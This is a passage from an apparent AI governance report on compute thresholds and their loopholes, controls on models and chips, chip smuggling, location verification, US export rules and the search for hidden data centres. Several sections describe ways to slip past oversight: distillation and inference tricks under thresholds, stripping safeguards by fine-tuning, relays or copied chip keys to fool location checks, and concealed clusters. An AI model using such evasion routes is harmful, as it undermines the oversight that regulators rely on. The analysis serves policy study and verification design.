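Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold. A developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled "student" that falls below. In one 2023 experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos put the possible reduction at up to about tenfold. They suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Either rule requires the regulator to know that a teacher existed, and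 the regulator would have to rely on the developer to disclose a secret one.

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained network and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. Published compute savings range from 20% to 76%. With a 50% saving, a model that would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch takes 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. This loophole seems the least worrying of the four, since ordinary algorithmic progress probably saves more than half the compute every year.

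The last technique is to spend more compute on each answer, for example by generating many attempts and keeping the best. In a 2024 experiment on coding problems, using 1,000 times the inference compute improved results as much as using more than 100 times the training compute. At that ratio, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer would then take 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about four minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, instead of a quarter of a second. This would be far too expensive for a free public service, but someone who needs only a few very good answers could easily afford it.

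Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the model's total. But the amount of inference depends on who is using the model and for what, and the developer of an open model can't know how much compute users will spend on a question.

### Automated AI research

A company could run an approved model on registered chips in a declared data centre and tell it to find better ways of training AI. The model would read papers, write code and design experiments that each stay below every training threshold. If it succeeded, the company could train a more capable model within the same limit. An inspector would find no violation, just as when an attack is launched from an approved data centre.

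Such a project could be small. Under the earlier assumptions for a model with 10 trillion parameters, 160 H100s, or 0.8% of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, could run 300 agents at once.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of advancing the research much. That was more than a year ago, and models have improved a good deal since. They also warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved, and might become impossible.

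Barnett and colleagues suggest adding a ban on accelerating AI research to the specification for a model's behavior. They rate this as technically ready, and it would make a commercial model less useful to outsiders planning such research. But the developer, who may have the most to gain from the research, writes the specification and can fine-tune the model to ignore it.

### What a supervisor would have to see

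The proposed controls differ in how much they reveal to a supervisor. The last column below is a judgement of how well each would work against the company just described.

| Control | What the supervisor must see | Effect on the secret research |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted-workload list | The code that each chip runs | Blocks unapproved experiments, but not the planning |
| Model-specific licence | A fingerprint of the weights, and the chips that hold them | None while the model stays the same |
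| Inference-only chips | The chips' design and the links between them | Slows experiments that involve training |
| Attested deployment | Signed reports of where each copy runs | Reveals the number of copies, but not their task |
| Inference monitoring | Requests and answers, or a trusted program's findings about them | Could detect it |
| Restricted release of weights | Everyone who holds a copy | None, since the developer has one |
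| Limits on consumer hardware | Sales of graphics cards, and perhaps their use | None |

A permitted-workload list would name very specific operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of running the Llama 70B model on one type of Nvidia server. An international authority would certify each operation and issue the low-level code for it, and the chips would run only code issued this way. This could stop even tiny amounts of fine-tuning, but it would require mass-producing new hardware. It would also create a great deal of work for the authority, since Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama by the end of 2024.

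A licence could instead name one model, the chips allowed to run it and an expiry date. The chip would compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the one in the licence. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check would detect the ten-example attack that a compute threshold misses. The check would also have to cover adapters, small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that chips can check a licence offline, which would suit military or industrial sites, and can slow down or stop when the licence expires. Binding the weights to approved chips would make such a licence harder to evade, but Barnett and colleagues say that there are not even working prototypes of models restricted to particular hardware.

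Chips built only for inference would make training inefficient, but Barnett and colleagues think developing them would take significant engineering effort. A quicker option would be to use existing chips and restrict the connections between them, since running a model needs much less networking than training it. A few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips can run a model efficiently, and separate groups need to exchange little more than tokens. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates limits on these links as feasible within a year, and an inspector could check much of the cabling without reading any code. However, fine-tuning on ten examples needs neither efficient chips nor a fast network, and methods that let distant sites train together further weaken limits on networking.

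*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes attested deployment for the most capable models. This would let an authority count their copies, but the prototypes the paper cites are far from achieving it. One moves a protected program between machines with a 0.7-second interruption, but that figure is for programs with at most 16 kilobytes of stored state. A one-terabyte model is about 60 million times larger.

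None of these controls reveals the purpose of the work. Ansari reports that the share of multiply-and-add instructions can help distinguish AI from other computing, but a model does much the same arithmetic whether it is drafting a contract or designing a training algorithm. To learn the purpose, a person or program has to read the model's inputs and outputs.

AI companies already monitor how their models are used to detect people seeking help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive these checks are. Prohibited AI research would be harder to recognise. Their draft treaty permits work on medical diagnosis but forbids research into better methods for training general models, and the code for the two could look very similar. Monitoring would also expose trade secrets and private conversations to the supervisor. An automated auditor that reported only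 suspected violations would reduce that intrusion, but Barnett and colleagues consider the technology immature. Inside an AI company, the auditor would also need protection from interference by the people and agents it monitored.

### The argument over open weights

A developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls the copies, so it can't close a user's account or repair a safeguard that somebody has removed by further training. Barnett and colleagues list two alternatives: limiting the release of models with dangerous abilities, and offering them only to selected users under supervision. Both are technically ready, but a regulator would need to see test results before publication and know who held the weights.

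It would also have to act fast. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a closed model has a dangerous ability today, an open model may well have it early next year, unless every developer close to that level holds back.

Restricting the publication of model weights has drawbacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with graphics processors, and China and the United States had 49 of the 101 such cloud regions. Elsewhere, downloading a capable model may be the only practical way for a government or university to have one under its own control. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders study and test a model without asking the company that made it, and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise the technology.

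The paper argues that restriction may also damage security by pushing users towards foreign or unsupervised services. This is plausible, but some of the evidence is weak. For example, the paper cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Staff ignoring office rules is little evidence of what people would do if they couldn't download a dangerous model.

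Its better argument is that closed models are vulnerable too. Qi and colleagues also stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, even though the model's weights were secret. Because OpenAI had kept the weights secret, it could still screen later fine-tuning jobs and ban customers, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* would therefore leave the weights open and govern the hardware. It proposes three initial rules: chips would keep a signed record of every training run above some threshold, the most capable models would run only as registered copies, and chips would report regularly to an authority or lose some of their abilities. The first rule has the same gap that the paper criticises in the EU's law, because removing safeguards takes far too little compute to reach a threshold. The rules would give an authority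 better information about dangerous uses, but by the paper's own account they don't restrict what anyone may build or how they deploy it.

Chips already sold are a more serious difficulty. The paper compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, in which governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated old equipment for years. But each old refrigerator added only a little to the damage, whereas one ungoverned cluster can run an entire dangerous model. Scher and colleagues likewise write that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

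Old chips wear out or become obsolete, typically within a few years, but better algorithms make the remaining ones more useful. Suppose half of today's ungoverned chips are gone in three years, and the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. The remaining half could then do 13 times as much work at that level as the whole stock can now. For many years, therefore, governing new chips can't replace withholding the weights of a model that would be dangerous in a few hundred copies.

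### Consumer hardware

Some of the ungoverned chips are in people's homes. Epoch AI estimates that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of gaming cards and personal computers, and possibly compulsory monitoring of some hardware, but rate such measures as far from ready. A supervisor could learn from sales records who owned a card, but would need software or a special chip inside a private computer to learn what the owner did with it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could work and say it would be morally undesirable even if it did. They would rather restrict research into better algorithms, to keep home computers from becoming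 dangerous.

A lighter rule could require sellers to report bulk purchases of cards. One card is enough for a household or a small office, but running thousands of copies of a model would take thousands of cards. Sellers could report such orders without inspecting anyone's computer. The rule would not stop a person who can cause serious harm with a single copy.

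## Preventing chips and remote access from reaching barred users

A record of bulk sales is useful only if someone decides which buyers may have the chips. Under American export law, this depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced accelerators to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the chips are going to Singapore (Mondaq, 2026). The same applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

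A barred company can still get computing power in two ways. Someone can smuggle chips to it, which is a form of diversion, or it can rent chips that stay in another country. Knowing where every chip is would expose smuggling but not rental, because a rented chip stays in the data centre named on its licence. Only the provider's customer records show who is using it.

### How smugglers move chips

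Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, about the minimum for training a frontier model.

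Prosecutors describe much the same pattern. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department indicted three people in November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, and charged another three in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

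The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. According to El Español, Reuters reported that a former Megaspeed executive had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of those chips reach Chinese companies. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says it complies with export law.

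### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, repeats an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That would be 6% of China's inference capacity and 10% of its training capacity, though higher estimates put the shares at 30% and 40%. The total is a poor guide to the size of the largest cluster anyone has built from smuggled chips, because the chips go to many different buyers.

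Nvidia's estimate of chip smuggling covers only the cases that investigators have discovered. Its spokesperson called smuggling a "nonfactor" and put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Some of those cases are large. A broker in New York pleaded guilty in one that involved $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. The servers probably contained fewer, since newer chips and complete servers cost more, but an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips a year still seems plausible.

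In October 2026 the security firm Lava found monitoring pages that server owners had left open to the internet. The pages listed 4,724 Nvidia graphics processors at addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 B300s, which are Blackwell-generation chips that need a US licence. Lava warned that a proxy server could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China.

In November, the researcher Will Depue looked for traces of Blackwell chips in published model weights. Before training starts, software fills a network with pseudorandom numbers, and the pattern of these numbers depends partly on the type of chip. Some of this pattern can survive training. According to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, Depue found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies. He reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's starting weights exactly on a Blackwell B300, but not on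 an older H100. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had previously disclosed their hardware. These results are good evidence that the Chinese developers used Blackwell chips, but they don't show where the chips were, because chips rented in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as smuggled ones.

### Licences, registries and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence partly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

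1,000 × 16 = 16,000

The strictest controls apply to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). They also apply to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area is high enough. Without that provision, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small, dense ones.

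BIS learns from a licence application who is buying the chips and where they are supposed to go, but this information is out of date as soon as someone moves them. A registry could keep it current if the manufacturer recorded each chip's identity, owner and location, and every later owner had to report a sale or a move. If a chip went missing, the authority would know whom to ask. But if the registry relied only on owners' reports, smugglers could file false ones.

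Someone therefore has to compare the records with the hardware. In an end-use check, an official or exporter confirms that the buyer is genuine and that the chips are in use where they should be. BIS also gives exporters a list of warning signs. One, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, is a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. BIS advises exporters to find out whether a data centre has the infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. Ten megawatts is enough for about 8,000 H100s at the power use given earlier.

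A site visit is good evidence for the day of the visit, but the owner can ship the chips out the next morning, and BIS has too few staff to repeat visits often. A whistleblower bill that the US Senate has passed would help, because an employee may know about false paperwork that no visiting inspector would see. The bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

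### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification would let an authority check where chips are repeatedly without sending inspectors. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers methods based on signal delay the most promising. El Español, drawing on an IEEE Spectrum article, calls this approach ping-based location verification and compares it to Apple's Find My service.

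It works in four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The authority calculates how far away the chip can be and compares this with its registered location.

The calculation relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If v is the signal's speed and t the time for the round trip, the distance d can be at most

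d = v × t / 2

A chip that replies within 1 millisecond must be within 150 km of the server, or within about 100 km if the signal went through fibre.

| Time for the round trip | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

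An authority that expects cheating should use the larger distance. Most internet traffic goes through fibre, but a smuggler could set up a radio link, on which signals travel almost as fast as in a vacuum.

Enforcing export controls rarely requires knowing a chip's exact address. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a server there gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in China, though it could be in Singapore or Thailand. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a 1-millisecond reply to a server there would not quite rule out that the chip is in China.

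Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. A signing delay of 4 milliseconds would add 600 km to the possible distance, so the landmarks have to be fairly close to the data centres. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 new servers, although a demonstration with H100s worked using ordinary servers rented in Google's cloud.

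### What a location check misses

Slowing down a chip's reply, a possibility AI Frontiers raises, would not help a smuggler much because a delay can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A chip in China would still fail the check, so making it look closer would be more useful to the smuggler.

One way to try this is to use a relay, a computer near the landmark that passes messages to a chip elsewhere. The relay can't sign the random number, so it has to wait for the chip to do so, and the extra distance delays the reply. The authority will detect this delay only if it sets a strict time limit. Suppose it accepts any reply to the Kuala Lumpur server within 20 milliseconds, to allow for slow networks. A round trip to Hainan over a direct fibre link takes about 19 milliseconds, so a chip there could just pass if it signed quickly enough. It would fail if the limit were 10 milliseconds.

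A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat even a strict limit by putting the key in a small computer beside the landmark. The computer would answer for the chip while the chip worked in China. James Petrie, of the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. That would deter an ordinary smuggler more than a state with a laboratory. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its measurable quirks instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

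A chip that sends no reply is harder to interpret. It may be broken, in storage, or in a lawful facility that has no internet connection, for example to protect model weights. It may also be running in China on a network that blocks the check. The authority can set a deadline and visit the owner of any chip that misses it, but a shell company may have vanished by then, so the penalty would have to fall on a distributor or manufacturer that wants to keep trading.

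Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip. An accelerator in Malaysia would return the same result whether a local hospital or a barred Chinese developer was using it.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or taking inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

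Companies could comply with the Act through site inspections, sworn statements or timed signals, according to Infobae. A smuggler will readily sign a false statement, so the Act's effect would depend heavily on which of these methods the Commerce Department accepted. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Act itself would not provide a way to switch off a diverted chip, since its text, quoted in Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, says that nothing in it requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

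Supporters argue that the checks would be cheap and that the technology already exists. IAPS researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They estimate that each landmark server would cost about $25,000 a year, so 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the $300 million involved in a single smuggling case. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found timed signals to be the cheapest option. The Center for AI Safety suggests periodic audits for facilities that have to stay offline.

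The chip industry's main technical objection is that nobody has shown the requirements to be workable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, made this argument in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

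Nvidia has since weakened the objection that tracking is infeasible. At the end of November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that the software collects measurements such as power use and network delay, signs them with credentials built into each chip and sends them to Nvidia for checking. This does not show that the software can withstand a smuggler who controls the server.

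The timetable is a fairer complaint, because the Act as introduced allowed 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters reply that the necessary key is already in Nvidia's chips, and IAPS thinks a software version could take as little as six months. The prospects for older chips are less certain. When Nvidia first demonstrated its location feature, it planned to start with Blackwell and was still exploring support for earlier generations, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

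Chip makers also fear losing customers who don't trust hardware that reports to an American company. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Timing a signed reply doesn't reveal the data a chip is processing, but a foreign government may not believe that or may object to any tracking. If enough buyers moved to Huawei, the United States would have less control over the world's chips. Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale when Transformer examined the argument in 2025, so this looks more like a long-term risk than an immediate one.

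### Renting chips abroad

In October 2023 BIS required a licence for chips going to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not explicitly say whether the requirement covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

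A Chinese developer had little reason to risk smuggling chips if it could rent the same ones under an apparently legal contract. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 might have limited such rentals by requiring licences worldwide and setting different conditions for different groups of countries, but the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the US Government Accountability Office found that this announcement was a rule that had to be submitted to Congress before it could formally take effect, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

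### The American rule of November 2026

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 repeals the Diffusion Rule and restricts rental directly. National Law Review (2026) sets out the main control. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with headquarters in China or another barred country access to more than 12 million units of TPP. In H100s, this is

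12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

The total covers data centres that work together as one pool, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several connected buildings. It is less clear whether the total covers chips that a customer rents from unrelated providers and joins with its own software. The summaries also differ on whether the limit applies to each barred customer separately or to all of them combined. National Law Review refers to access for "a company", but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to "companies". The difference matters for a data centre with several small Chinese customers.

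The limit still allows substantial AI work. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about 116 days for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years for 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule could therefore slow the training of the largest models in rented data centres, but it does little to keep a barred company from training a mid-sized model or running an existing one.

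The rule may also require a licence if the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one. If a data centre starts giving barred companies access above the limit after the chips have arrived, the rule treats that change of use as a new transfer, and the owner needs a licence for it. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt, provided the operator reports them.

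For enforcement, the rule relies on foreign data centres to check their customers' identities. An exporter has to obtain information about those checks, including whether people or companies in barred countries own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This gives the exporter a good reason to ask, but a front company can still hide its Chinese owners.

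A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports each month who received the chips, which models and how many. The reports are useful as a partial registry, but they don't have to include serial numbers, so an officer who found a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could not easily match it to a particular shipment.

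BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions or new licence requirements. Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. These disclosures would help investigators find chips that arrived in Malaysia but never drew power there.

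BIS also claims that some rental was already illegal. It reads the 2023 restriction as having always covered chips whose exclusive or primary remote user was a barred company, meaning one that used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises exporters that broke this requirement to report themselves. Yet in its May 2026 guidance, BIS had told genuine data centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using their chips because of that guidance (BIS, 2026). Companies that relied on a narrower reading of the restriction will probably contest the claim.

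The repeal of the Diffusion Rule also removes its export control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, but without it, the United States has one fewer legal tool to keep finished models from reaching companies that can't buy the chips to train their own.

The new rule sets conditions on exports and transfers of chips, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents accelerators inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig describes the requirement as applying to data centres outside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let BIS directly regulate foreign users' remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act, also has provisions against Chinese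 use of chips in overseas data centres.

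## Finding undeclared data centres and chip production

A smuggler has to hide from customs officers, land registries and power companies, but a state that secretly breaks a treaty controls all of these. It can issue false import records, close a military site to inspectors and imprison an employee who talks. Its rivals therefore have to look for undeclared chips without records they can trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats finding undeclared clusters as a separate problem from checking declared work. Inspectors have to confirm that declared jobs obey the rules and that declared clusters do nothing else. They also have to confirm that no undeclared clusters exist, whether in a secret building or behind a wall in a known data centre. Replaying training steps on a declared cluster cannot detect a forbidden run that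 takes place somewhere else.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could search for secret buildings directly, or they could count chips and see how many are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours counting. Of the world's tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips, and several small sites can work together as one large one. Chips come from very few factories, which makes their number easier to establish. The calculation is simple:

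missing = produced − confirmed at declared sites − confirmed destroyed

Factory records give a first count of the accelerators produced. Inspectors could check it against sales of high-bandwidth memory, since each type of accelerator needs a known amount. They would also have to watch factories destroy chips that fail testing, because a factory could otherwise record good chips as scrap and keep them.

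If factories have made 10 million accelerators as fast as an H100 and the inspectors' count could be wrong by 1%, then 100,000 chips may be unaccounted for. At 40% of their top speed, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

The tolerable error in a chip count depends on the size of the run that the treaty forbids. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so a count of 10 million chips would have to be correct to within 0.29%. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes only 290 chips, or 0.003% of the total, and no realistic count would be that exact.

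The figure of 100,000 chips is a worst case, because some missing chips will have broken or been thrown away, and the rest may have many different owners. If the same 1% error applied to a state with a tenth of the world's chips, that state could hide 10,000. Those chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but they would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Today's public figures are much less exact than 1%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, which leaves 22% without a confirmed owner. It had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and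 they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors who could read the manufacturers' sales records should be able to account for more of the chips.

The count also leaves out ordinary computers and phones, which seems acceptable for the largest training runs. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Even a powerful government could hardly organise that in secret.

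### Inspecting declared sites

A state would start by listing its data centres and the chips in each, with their identifiers. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of those chips. At a site with 10,000 listed chips, checking 500 would have a more than 99% chance of revealing a gap if 100 were missing, but only about a 40% chance if ten were. Labels are easy to copy, so each sampled chip should also have to sign a message with its built-in key.

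Inspecting a sample of chips shows only what is at a site that day, so cameras and guarded exits would have to show that no chips leave between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify* cites nuclear treaties as a precedent for this kind of shared monitoring. Parts constantly move in and out of a large data centre for repair, so inspectors would need to log the identifier of every accelerator that enters or leaves. Otherwise the state could remove working chips by claiming they need repair, or show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

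Inspectors can look for a cluster hidden inside a declared site by comparing the building's floor plan, power supply and cooling with the declared equipment. If a site declares 20,000 H100s, which draw about 25 megawatts, but can power and cool 50 megawatts of computers, inspectors should ask to see the remaining rooms. Spare capacity doesn't prove cheating, because owners often build for later expansion.

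The draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would also make inspection easier. Inspectors who found 100 accelerators in an undeclared building would not need to work out what the chips were doing.

### Searching from a distance

Outsiders can find some data centres without inspections. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. Its researchers use news reports and building permits to find an address, then look in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. But Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centres below 100 megawatts are too obscure for this method and could together provide a lot of computing power. A state would also not publish building permits for a data centre it wanted to hide.

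Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's test of software that recognises data centres in images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but cooling requirements are a physical reason for a limit around this size. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres, while a site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

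The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size of site with the running times calculated earlier. Their descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100s | Power | View from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusual cooling plant for the building's size | 3 days | 290 days |
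| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Like a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |

Satellites are therefore a useful check on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would take years to reach it. They are a poor check on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach within a month. A state with 100,000 hidden chips could divide them among 100 such sites and finish a separate run of that size at each one.

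Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone inspection of a new 50-megawatt data centre. The rooftop cooling units were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the site was not yet running. A suspected state can refuse drones access to its airspace, but satellites don't need permission.

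Power records can reveal a large load that stays almost constant day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so this evidence alone doesn't show that a site is used for AI. Data centres are also numerous, with an estimated 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The state's own utilities supply the records, and a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in them.

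### Deliberate concealment

A state could put a data centre underground, inside a factory or on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s in underwater capsules. They found that submarine cables could easily supply the roughly 150 megawatts it would need, and that seawater would cool it well. Infrared cameras would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm. Listening for the machinery might work slightly better, but it would be hard to tell whose machinery it was.

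Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data centre underwater. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to reconnect or clean parts by hand. They couldn't do this inside a sealed capsule, so it would need a great deal of spare equipment. Construction would also be hard to hide, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables, and other states can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground or disguised sites on land are more likely.

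Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s from all these methods together. But they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state makes a serious effort, and they expect this part of verification to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Suppliers, employees and spies

A hidden data centre still needs transformers, chillers, network switches and people to install them. Inspectors can compare suppliers' sales with the equipment at declared sites. Foreign suppliers' records are the most useful because the suspected state can't easily falsify them.

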